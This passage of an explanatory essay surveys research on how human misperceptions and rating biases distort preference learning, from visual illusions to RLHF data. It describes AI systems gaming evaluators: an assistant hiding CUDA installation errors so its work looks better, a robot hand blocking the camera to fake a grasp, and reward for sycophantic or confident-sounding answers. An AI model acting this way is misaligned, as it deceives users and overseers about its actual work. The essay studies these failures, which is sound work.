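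Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to be exactly where the data are. That seems right for passively collected data. Their argument is less reassuring when a system chooses which options people judge, since a search for high ratings will tend to find whatever people overrate.

Their positive result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Write π(a | s; θ) for the probability that a person with reward parameters θ takes action a in situation s. The assumption is that, for some constant c > 0 and all θ and θ′,

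log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + ∇log π(a | s; θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

where ∇ is the slope with respect to θ. If θ is a single number, a graph of the log-probability of any action against θ has at most one peak and curves downward at least as sharply as c requires. An action that has become less attractive as θ rises can't become attractive again. Under this assumption,

expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL(π* ‖ π̃)

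Here θ* is the person's real parameter, θ̃ is the learner's estimate, π* is the real behavior, and π̃ is the assumed model. The KL divergence measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the real ones, and is zero when they match. If c = 2 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.01.

Suppose the data is unlimited, and let d be the distance between θ̃ and θ*. Because θ̃ is the best-fitting value, the curvature means that it fits the data at least (c/2)d² better than θ* does. No value can fit better than the true distribution of behavior, and the KL divergence measures how much worse the model at θ* fits than that distribution. So (c/2)d² can't exceed the divergence.

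The assumption can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up is therefore evidence for two separate ranges of θ.

They tested the relationship in two kinds of game:

- In three grid worlds, a simulated player could head for a distant goal past lava or settle for a nearby waypoint. The learner had to infer how much the goal was worth. Some players underestimated their chance of slipping, and others were too impatient.
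- In Lunar Lander, a player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged the effect of the engines, and others hadn't finished learning the game.

In both games, small errors in the model of the player led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the learner's model shifted from a near-perfect player toward this imitation, its inferences about the landing pad became more accurate, and there was no sign of a small modeling error causing a terrible inference.

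This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number in each game, and the researchers had specified what that number meant. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. A very small reward function and its opposite are close by that measure, though they rank policies in opposite orders. They add that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity typically holds.

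Strong illusions are large modeling errors. If students really value the correct answer about Linda 1 point more than the wrong one, the standard model with β = 1 predicts that 27% will choose wrongly, but 85% did. The KL divergence is about 0.74, so the bound allows a large error. Still, the result gives a reason to expect that a better model of the illusion would help.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

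In the cases so far, the person could see everything relevant. People who rate an AI agent's work often can't, because the agent may have read web pages or run commands that the raters never look at. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF does in this case.

In their model, a judge sees some record of events, forms a belief about what happened, and rates the record by how good they expect the events to have been. Ordinary RLHF takes these ratings as ratings of the events themselves. With enough data, it therefore trains a system to maximize judged quality instead of actual quality. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to the policy that is actually best:

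- **Deceptive inflation:** the judge overestimates the system's work by more on average, and the work looks better overall.
- **Overjustification:** the judge underestimates the work by less on average, but the work is actually worse. An example is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much they did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the events fully determine the record, a system that is optimal by the judge's ratings but not actually optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Despite its name, deceptive inflation doesn't require intent to deceive.

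In the main example, an AI assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success brings the total value to 11 and failure to −4, while stopping after the driver is worth 1. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user dislikes having errors hidden. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried. A hidden failure therefore appears to the user to be worth −2, the average of −5 and 1.

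If the installation works half the time, the options compare like this:

| Assistant's policy | Judged value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Stop after the driver | −2 | 1 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. A more suspicious user would prevent this, because hiding errors looks worse than showing them once the user assigns a probability above 5/6 to a hidden failure.

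The user's suspicion can do harm when the installation rarely works. Suppose it succeeds 10% of the time and the user is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 but looks like −4.4 to the user. Trying the installation openly is worth −2.5 and looks that way to the user, so RLHF selects it. This is an example of overjustification, in which the assistant makes a probably useless attempt because stopping would look suspicious.

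The judges in these examples reason sensibly from limited evidence, but the theorem allows any belief, so it also covers illusions that give people false beliefs. Choosing the line with fins over the plain one is deceptive inflation, because people overestimate its length and judge it the longer of the two.

One remedy is to tell the learner what the judge believes on seeing each record. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated judges in four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, the assistant in the table kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were switched off, so the judge's comparisons reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. The learner can give a very high value to success with errors hidden as long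 as it lowers the other to match, and no amount of comparison data would correct this. In the case with the suspicious user, the learner found the best policy even though some ambiguity remained, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck.

In other tasks the comparisons do determine the values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Lang and colleagues proved that small mistakes about the judge's beliefs then cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. But someone still has to find out what those beliefs are, and they differ from one judge to another. In a complicated task, nobody has a belief about every detail of what happened. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what judges expect about the features they care about, or letting judges question the AI system directly, which would require a way to get truthful answers from it.

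## Perceptual illusions as errors that machines can learn and produce

Telling a learner what its judges believe requires a theory of how the judges form their beliefs. Vision scientists have such theories for some illusions and can test them, because they can measure the right answer with a ruler or a light meter. Perception is therefore a good place to test whether human errors are regular enough for the argument to hold, and whether machines can learn these errors and produce images that cause them.

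### Why a good guess can be wrong

Faint moving patterns look slower than they are. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) explains this and several other mistakes with a model of an observer who makes the best possible guess from noisy measurements, assuming that slow movements are more common than fast ones. When a pattern has strong contrast, the measurement is reliable and mostly determines the guess. When the pattern is faint, the measurement is less reliable, so the expectation of slow movement has more influence and the observer guesses a slower speed.

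For stripes drifting at speed v, the model reduces to

estimated speed = v × E / (E + k)

Here E measures how sharply brightness varies across the stripes and grows with the square of the contrast. The constant k is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the speeds the observer expects. For illustration, suppose E is 9 times k at full contrast, so that the observer's estimate is 90% of the true speed. Cutting the contrast to a third divides E by 9, which lowers the estimate to 50%. Weiss and colleagues mention that this effect may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

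Errors about direction can also be large. A thin, faint rhombus that moves sideways appears to move diagonally. Each edge on its own shows only its speed at right angles to its length. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so they give little information about movement in other directions, and the best guess is close to the slowest motion that roughly fits, which is diagonal. A fat rhombus correctly appears to move sideways. Weiss and colleagues showed three people a range of faint rhombuses from thin to fat, and the model closely matched the directions they reported. The model's only adjustable number is k, and no value of k would make it predict more accurate judgments for thin rhombuses than for fat ones. The model also accounts for an older experiment in which one person saw certain overlapping stripes move about 55° away from their true direction.

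The model predicts the direction of people's errors better than their size. It didn't reproduce the exact relation between contrast and perceived speed, although a version based on perceived contrast came closer. Weiss and colleagues also had no direct evidence that slow movements are more common. Still, the vision scientist Wilson Geisler wrote in a commentary that these illusions may be just what a rational perceptual system would produce.

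Two assumptions and one number predict many of these errors, which fits Yudkowsky's description of raters' mistakes as compactly describable. A system that learned to predict how fast things look would have to learn the effect of contrast. If people rated a warehouse robot on how slowly it moved near them, painting it the color of the floor could improve its ratings without slowing it down. Giving up the expectation that causes the error would make people's guesses worse on average if slow movements really are more common. Tversky and Kahneman took a similar view of errors in judgment.

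The Müller-Lyer illusion can fool people even when one line is much longer than the other. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, people judged which of two lines in the illusion was longer. When the lengths differed by 28 to 36%, non-experts were wrong 13% of the time and people with visual expertise were wrong 4% of the time. The experts had no advantage when the difference was 20% or less.

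People also differ in how strongly each illusion affects them. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* (Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues, 2026), 30 people adjusted figures for 13 illusions until the figures looked right. Someone who was very susceptible to one illusion was not reliably more susceptible to the others. Earlier studies had found the same weak relation between illusions, even though people usually get similar results when they repeat the same test. A learner therefore can't describe a judge's susceptibility with a single number, and would need separate data on each illusion to predict that person's errors well.

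### Illusions from ordinary pictures

A neural network can acquire human-like illusions without any data on what people see. *The Art of Deception* (Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers ran this process backward, which turns a picture into noise, on a well-known illusion with two identical gray squares, one on white and one on black. People see the square on white as darker, and after a few steps the model's version of that square had become darker too.

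The test was repeated on 22,366 images in which people see certain regions as darker than they are. The diffusion model darkened those regions enough to meet the strictest of three thresholds in 84% of the images, compared with 37% for an older model based on vision science. However, a model that darkened everything would also score well on this measure.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues' second experiment is stronger evidence because it tested new images on people. They chose two patches of the same color and had a diffusion model paint a scene around them. At each step, they adjusted the picture to move the model's internal representations of the two patches toward different colors. Fifteen people then viewed 40 of these images and 40 control images in a dark room and said whether the patches matched. They called the patches different in 64% of the illusion images and 13% of the controls. The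 researchers had already synthesized illusions with other generative networks in 2022.

Here an optimizer created illusions that work on people by using a model in place of a human viewer. The model had learned only what pictures look like. Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that it treats an unusual image as if it were natural, and that people's visual systems do much the same. If so, a system could learn to predict some human illusions before it receives any human ratings. But the researchers chose the goal of making equal patches look different, rather than the system arriving at it by trying to please people.

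*Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* found new illusions in a similar way. It used a network that predicts images to find parts of a still photograph and a painting where the predictions implied a lot of movement, then arranged those parts in rings. All five people tested saw movement in the two designs and agreed on the direction each one turned. The apparent movement was slow, between 0.18 and 0.96 degrees per second.

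### What looks longer and what is longer

Researchers can question a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, much as they would question a person. In an early study, *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested 12 versions of four models with 1,600 questions. Many answers revealed nothing about illusions, because the models couldn't tell that two objects were identical even without one. Larger models generally gave human-like answers more often, but each trend was based on only four sizes of a model.

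In *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) built a set of 19,000 more realistic images and had 241 people check them. An image counted as an illusion only if it fooled at least three of its five viewers. After being trained to compare colors in images without illusions, the models got more than 75% of such questions right but did much worse on illusions. Some of their mistakes matched people's, while others matched neither what people saw nor the actual pixels. Larger models again gave more human-like answers. Asking about pixel values instead of human perception made little difference.

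These models had trouble separating appearance from fact, but some newer ones can do it. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new images based on 25 classical illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Some questions asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer. Others asked how the picture looks, and one version first told the model that the lines were the same length. The table gives the results with and without "thinking," which lets a model reason before it answers.

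| Model | Illusion answers about the physical fact | Illusion answers about appearance, after hearing the truth | Choices that followed the illusion, after hearing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no thinking | 13% | 71% | 55% |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 77% |
| Sonnet, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 81% |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 85% |

The last column is included because the question "Even so, which line looks longer?" prompts a model to pick a line. It covers the 13 illusions that have two sides, such as two lines or two grays, and excludes answers of "same." Watanabe drew a second version of each of these illusions with the misleading elements reversed, which should reverse the difference people see. A model that always answered "top" would score 50%, roughly Haiku's score without thinking. In the other three settings, the answers usually switched sides when the misleading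 elements did, and Sonnet's always did for the Müller-Lyer figure.

Sonnet's answers resemble those of Fodor's viewer, who has watched someone measure the lines but still sees one as longer. Watanabe points out that the model may only have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data can't settle this. The difference may not matter much for a value learner, because either way the model can give both the measured answer and the answer a person would give, like the direct translator and the human simulator in the imaginary vault. Which answer a learner comes to rely on would then depend on the feedback it gets.

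Watanabe also drew control images without the elements that cause each illusion, and for several figures the models still reported the illusion. For example, the Ouchi pattern normally seems to shimmer, and the models nearly always said that its control version was moving. They seem to have recognized the figure and given the answer that usually goes with it.

Older models behaved similarly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) altered six classic illusions so that the usual answer became false, and five models still gave that answer about 78% of the time. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) attributes the error to training data in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is one. It adds that the models err only toward saying that the illusion holds, whereas a designer can fool people in either direction.

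These false reports of motion would limit what a system could do with its predictions. If it tried to impress people with a moving pattern and chose the Ouchi figure that looks still to them, they would see a still picture and rate it as one, so only the model would be mistaken. Watanabe collected no human answers, so we don't know how closely the models match people on the new drawings that do contain illusions.

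A model can also be less susceptible than people to some illusions. *IllusionVQA* (Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4V with the majority answer of three people on a large set of illusions. The people did far better overall (91% to 63%), but the model did better on illusions of size (70% to 63%) and color (83% to 61%). These two categories had only 46 and 23 questions, so the exact gaps mean little.

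### Images optimized to change what people see

Changes that people barely notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) gives the usual definition of these adversarial examples. For any image i that a classifier f labels correctly, and any chosen wrong label, the image i + δ is a targeted adversarial example if f gives it that label and the change δ stays within a small limit ε. In the paper's illustration, a standard network labels a photograph of bananas as a crocodile after each pixel is changed by no more than 1% of the brightness range.

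Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that nobody could create adversarial examples for people by altering an arbitrary photograph to make them see whatever the designer chooses. They also argue that no known illusion does this, because illusions depend on particular arrangements, such as the Müller-Lyer fins that make a line look longer. They accept that, strictly speaking, the question is open. The usual way to find adversarial examples is to calculate how each pixel affects a network's output, and nobody can do that calculation for a human brain.

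A model of human vision can take the brain's place in the calculation. Elsayed and colleagues tried a version of this in 2018, using images altered to mislead networks. According to Wichmann and Geirhos, the changes affected people's answers somewhat, but the conditions were extreme. Each image appeared for only 63 to 71 milliseconds, and people chose between two similar categories, such as cabbage and broccoli. Even without the changes, they would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues reported that subtle changes like these influence both human and machine perception.

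Later work used networks made robust by training on adversarial examples. Small, meaningless changes mislead these networks less easily, so an optimizer is more likely to make changes that also affect people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in which images optimized against robust networks also affected what people reported.

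Reznik and colleagues then tested how far the resemblance goes. They took four robust classifiers, two at a time, and searched for images that the two would confidently label differently, so that one might say "lion" and the other "race car". They searched among the outputs of an image generator to keep the images reasonably natural. They made 1,008 images this way, and 60 people chose between the two labels.

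The classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given choice. It is more informative that none of the four did noticeably better than the others, even though people largely agreed among themselves. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. These agreed with a participant 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time.

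An optimizer that searches for images that fool a model of human vision may exploit errors that people share or errors that only the model makes, but only images that exploit shared errors also fool people. A more accurate model has fewer errors of its own, so more of the search would go toward errors that people share.

The conjecture about bananas and crocodiles, if right, rules out a system that could use invisible edits to make people see anything in any picture. The argument about value learners doesn't depend on that ability. A system that designs a whole picture can make changes as large as it likes, and it needs only one illusion that raises its score. The fins on a Müller-Lyer figure, for example, make equal lines look unequal even though everyone can see the fins.

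### The robot hand

A system trained on human preferences produced a false appearance as early as 2017. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a project with DeepMind that used human comparisons to train simulated robots and game players. The method, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, follows the three steps of RLHF, but people compare short video clips of a system's behavior and keep judging new clips during training.

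The method can work very well. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which an evaluator made in less than an hour. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

Another robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to block the camera's view of it with its hand, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips. In a flat image, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for evaluators to judge. OpenAI doesn't report how often evaluators had been fooled.

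The robot probably didn't need to understand human vision to do this. Training would have reinforced the behavior once it earned high scores, as with fins that a system draws by chance. Continued feedback didn't prevent this because the people giving it saw the same flat image.

In Lang and colleagues' terms, this is deceptive inflation, because people overestimated the robot's work and it looked better as a result. The evaluators lacked depth information, and they judged better once they had it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, people can see both lines completely and one still looks longer. The case shows that a preference learner can exploit a visual mistake, but it doesn't show what such a learner would do with an illusion that remains after people know the truth.

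None of the experiments described so far trained a value learner on a classical illusion. Perhaps the closest is one by Kubota and colleagues (2021), which the survey *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. Kubota and colleagues trained networks on people's judgments of illusions, so the correct output was what people saw, not what was physically there. The networks came close to the human judgments, and in some cases their illusions were stronger than people's. In those cases the networks amplified the illusions in their predictions, much as a network in a later experiment enlarged people's slight bias in judging arrays of faces. But Kubota and colleagues' networks only predicted judgments and didn't design images that people would judge favorably.

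A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could ask people which of two lines in a Müller-Lyer figure is longer, train a reward model on the answers, and have a system design lines on a fixed budget to score well under it. Measuring the lines would then show whether the system had used the budget to lengthen them or to add fins. Watanabe has released code that draws Müller-Lyer figures with adjustable fin lengths and angles, which would provide much of the material for the test.

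## Systematic errors found in the judgments used to train AI

Most of the judgments that developers use to train language models concern text, and no physical measurement can show which of two answers is better. Psychologists have documented many biases in human judgment, but researchers have measured only a few of them in preference data. The evidence of bias is good for confident tone, mixed for agreement with the user, and thin for length.

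### Confident tone and length

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models answer how-to questions, summarize news articles and write product descriptions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Crowdworkers then looked for specific kinds of error in each output, and their guidelines asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 outputs. The table gives the share of outputs marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

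| Tone | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers missed errors in every style and also got the order of the styles backward, finding the most errors in the cautious outputs, where the researchers found the fewest. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' sample had only about 60 outputs in each style, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is a difference of a couple of outputs. The effect of tone on the crowdworkers is much larger. In cautious outputs, they marked more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did, but in confident outputs they marked less than a tenth as many.

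A confident tone changes how accurate an answer looks without making it more accurate, much as the fins on a Müller-Lyer line change how long the line looks. When separate groups rated outputs for overall quality and for assertiveness, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that confidence causes high ratings, because good answers may also sound more confident.

In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing to answer lowered an output's quality rating the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. People also had trouble judging accuracy separately from other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers included some outputs that answered a different question from the one shown. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though an irrelevant answer can be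 true.

The evidence on length is weaker. Quality ratings rose with length until the outputs became repetitive. The researchers deliberately varied tone but not length, so longer outputs may have scored better because they contained more useful information.

These results are from 2023, and the models included Llama 2. Newer models make different mistakes, so the exact percentages are out of date even if the effect of tone remains.

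### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) is the usual source for the claim that human feedback rewards sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labeled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's views. A statistical model using these labels correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 71.3% of comparisons it hadn't seen, making it about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

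With everything else equal, no single feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive, and truthful answers also had an advantage. In the standard model of choice with β = 1, a 56% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points, compared with 1.73 for the wrong answer about Linda. So this bias is small, although training can enlarge it.

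Sharma and colleagues also collected new judgments about 266 misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers compared an answer that corrected the user and explained why with an answer that convincingly agreed. The agreeing answer was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The crowdworkers weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so this experiment mainly tests whether people can spot a persuasive falsehood and provides little evidence about whether they enjoy hearing that they are right.

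Agreeing with someone isn't a mistake if they are right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had a language model label the claims in three datasets and score each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user). In a test on 299 examples, the model's labels matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

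The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Judges | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
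| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Some of this preference is not an error, because the more agreeable answer sometimes agrees with a user who is right.

The last column is better evidence of error. Voters on Chatbot Arena favored agreement more strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid. But a language model labeled those moral claims invalid, and people might dispute some of the labels. The two answers a voter compares also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may have been better in other ways.

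The bias varies too much between datasets to treat it as a fixed fact about people. When more was at stake for the user, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A reward model could therefore learn to score agreement quite differently depending on whose judgments it was trained to predict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when a dataset is full of valid claims, people might have good reasons to prefer agreement, but a model trained on their judgments could still learn to favor agreement in general. They didn't train models on the three datasets to test this.

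### People who have no preference

So far I have treated every choice as a sign, perhaps a distorted one, of what someone prefers.

 

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that annotators often have no preference to express. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to say something.
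- A constructed preference is one that the person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or the occasion.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the procedure, such as a misunderstood task or an answer that nobody read properly.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, although it may not be fully settled.

Much of the argument comes from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two actual chatbot answers is often easier than answering an abstract political question, so the survey results may not carry over.

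The paper proposes four tests of consistency. An annotator can judge the same item twice, judge two wordings of the same item, see the same two answers in a different order, or judge several items that involve the same value. For the first three tests, the score is the share of pairs on which the annotator gives the same answer. On a 100-point scale, ratings within about 15 points count as the same. Someone who chooses between two answers at random would score about 50%. The paper reports no results on order, so an order effect in these annotators remains an assumption from psychology.

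The test of repeated items used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In 44 cases, one person rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Someone could reasonably see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

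These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because they include only inconsistent ratings. The researchers also classified the cases partly by content. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about them. But people gave these ratings during conversations, and the same greeting might be welcome in one and out of place in another. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear. It was 20% of 683 pairs of similar items in the main analysis, but 55% of 43,933 pairs in a later check with the same similarity threshold.

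To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

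Some of this inconsistency is noise. For two prompts about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. That difference remains after averaging over 91 people, so it looks like a systematic effect of wording. It could also mean that the prompts weren't equivalent. Only one researcher judged whether they were. A request to ignore alarms may sound more like sabotage than a request to maximize power.

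### An absent preference and a distorted one

When an illusion distorts a person's choice, there is still an underlying preference for the learner to recover. Someone who picks a line because its fins make it look longer still wants the longer line. But if someone has no preference between two answers, there is no better answer for the learner to find. In that case, one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations is correct, the one in which the person acts without wanting anything.

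Suppose 40 of 100 annotators prefer answer A and pick it 88% of the time, while the other 60 have no preference. If those 60 toss coins, A wins about 65% of the comparisons. A reward model would still rank A first, though it would underestimate A's lead. But if 80% of the 60 pick answer B because it is longer, A wins only 47%. The reward model would then favor B, even though no annotator prefers it. (The numbers are invented.)

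A better model of each annotator wouldn't solve this problem, because a developer who tailored answers to the 60 would be serving preferences that don't exist. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, which requires a way to recognize them.

Constructed preferences are harder to classify. Ghafouri and colleagues think it can be reasonable to treat someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings from annotators who had just checked outputs for a list of errors followed those errors more closely than other annotators' ratings did. The checklist changed what people paid attention to, and it may well have improved their judgment.

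### Whether inconsistency shows error

Someone who rates two equally harmful requests at 100 and 0 must be wrong about at least one of them, but the ratings don't show which. Consistent ratings reveal even less about errors, because people can make the same mistake every time. Someone who misjudges the Müller-Lyer figure does so again and again, and would therefore pass a test that repeats items. So would an annotator who always trusts confident answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that these tests also can't detect when two annotators consistently understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive.

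This limits what one can conclude from their most striking results. They split the PluriHarms annotators into two halves by consistency, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. They also report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency makes judgments more lenient.

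However, the measure behind these results compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. It divides how much a person's ratings vary across prompts on one theme by how much they vary across random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every privacy prompt at 70 therefore counts as very consistent. Someone who gives 20 to a question about how schools record grades and 80 to a request for students' personal details counts as less consistent, but may just be judging more carefully.

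The 13 points are the difference between the two halves, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as the shift that filtering causes. If the halves are equal in size, the overall average lies midway between them, so dropping the less consistent half raises it by only about 6.6 points.

In a simulation in the paper's appendix with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. This is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects what a model would learn to treat as harmful, but not that the stricter annotators are right.

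### A proposal to audit raters' states

The same annotator might also judge differently under different working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for this but have no data from raters. They focus mainly on prolonged stress and distress, but also suggest checking whether judgments drift over a working session, as one would expect if raters get tired.

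They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and put off practical advice. For example, if raters would normally pick the comforting reply half the time, but strained raters make 20% of the judgments and are 15 percentage points more likely to pick it, the overall figure rises to 53%. Recruiting more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift.

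Shared conditions can also make a dataset less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group correlate at 0.1, all 1,000 raters together provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

Most of the evidence that raters are under strain comes from content moderators, who have described repeated exposure to violent material, heavy workloads and little support. Some companies that employ moderators may also employ people to compare chatbot answers, but public sources don't show how much the two workforces overlap.

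The most direct of the proposal's five predictions is that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows as they see more distressing content. Testing it would require records that AI companies keep private. The planned pilot study would instead use 200 prompts on three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from successive stages of its training, to test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It couldn't show that strained raters caused that style, since a company might want a warm chatbot. Better evidence would come from following the same raters over time, or from comparing their judgments under neutral and stressful conditions.

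### When a preference counts as an error

If distressed raters turned out to prefer warmer replies, they wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because they might understand better than other raters what a grieving person needs. Whether their bias toward warmth is an error depends on the standard for a good reply.

The findings on confident tone come closest to showing an error because the crowdworkers were trying to find false statements, and others could check whether they had succeeded. The people who rated overall quality were instead told to use whatever criteria they thought important and to consider how happy they would be with the answer. Someone who rates long answers highly because they like them has followed these instructions correctly.

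An annotator who picks a long answer because they wrongly believe it is more thorough produces the same data as one who simply likes long answers. Researchers could tell the two apart by showing annotators what they missed and letting them choose again. An annotator who still picks the long answer, knowing that the short one contains the same information, probably just likes long answers. If an annotator drops a confident answer on learning that it is false, they probably wanted the truth all along.

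## Two ways in which training enlarges a small bias

Most biases researchers have measured in preference data are small, but a system trained on that data can still end up with a large bias. This can happen when a model has to guess in cases it can't tell apart, or when training pushes a system toward whatever a reward model scores highly.

### Sad faces

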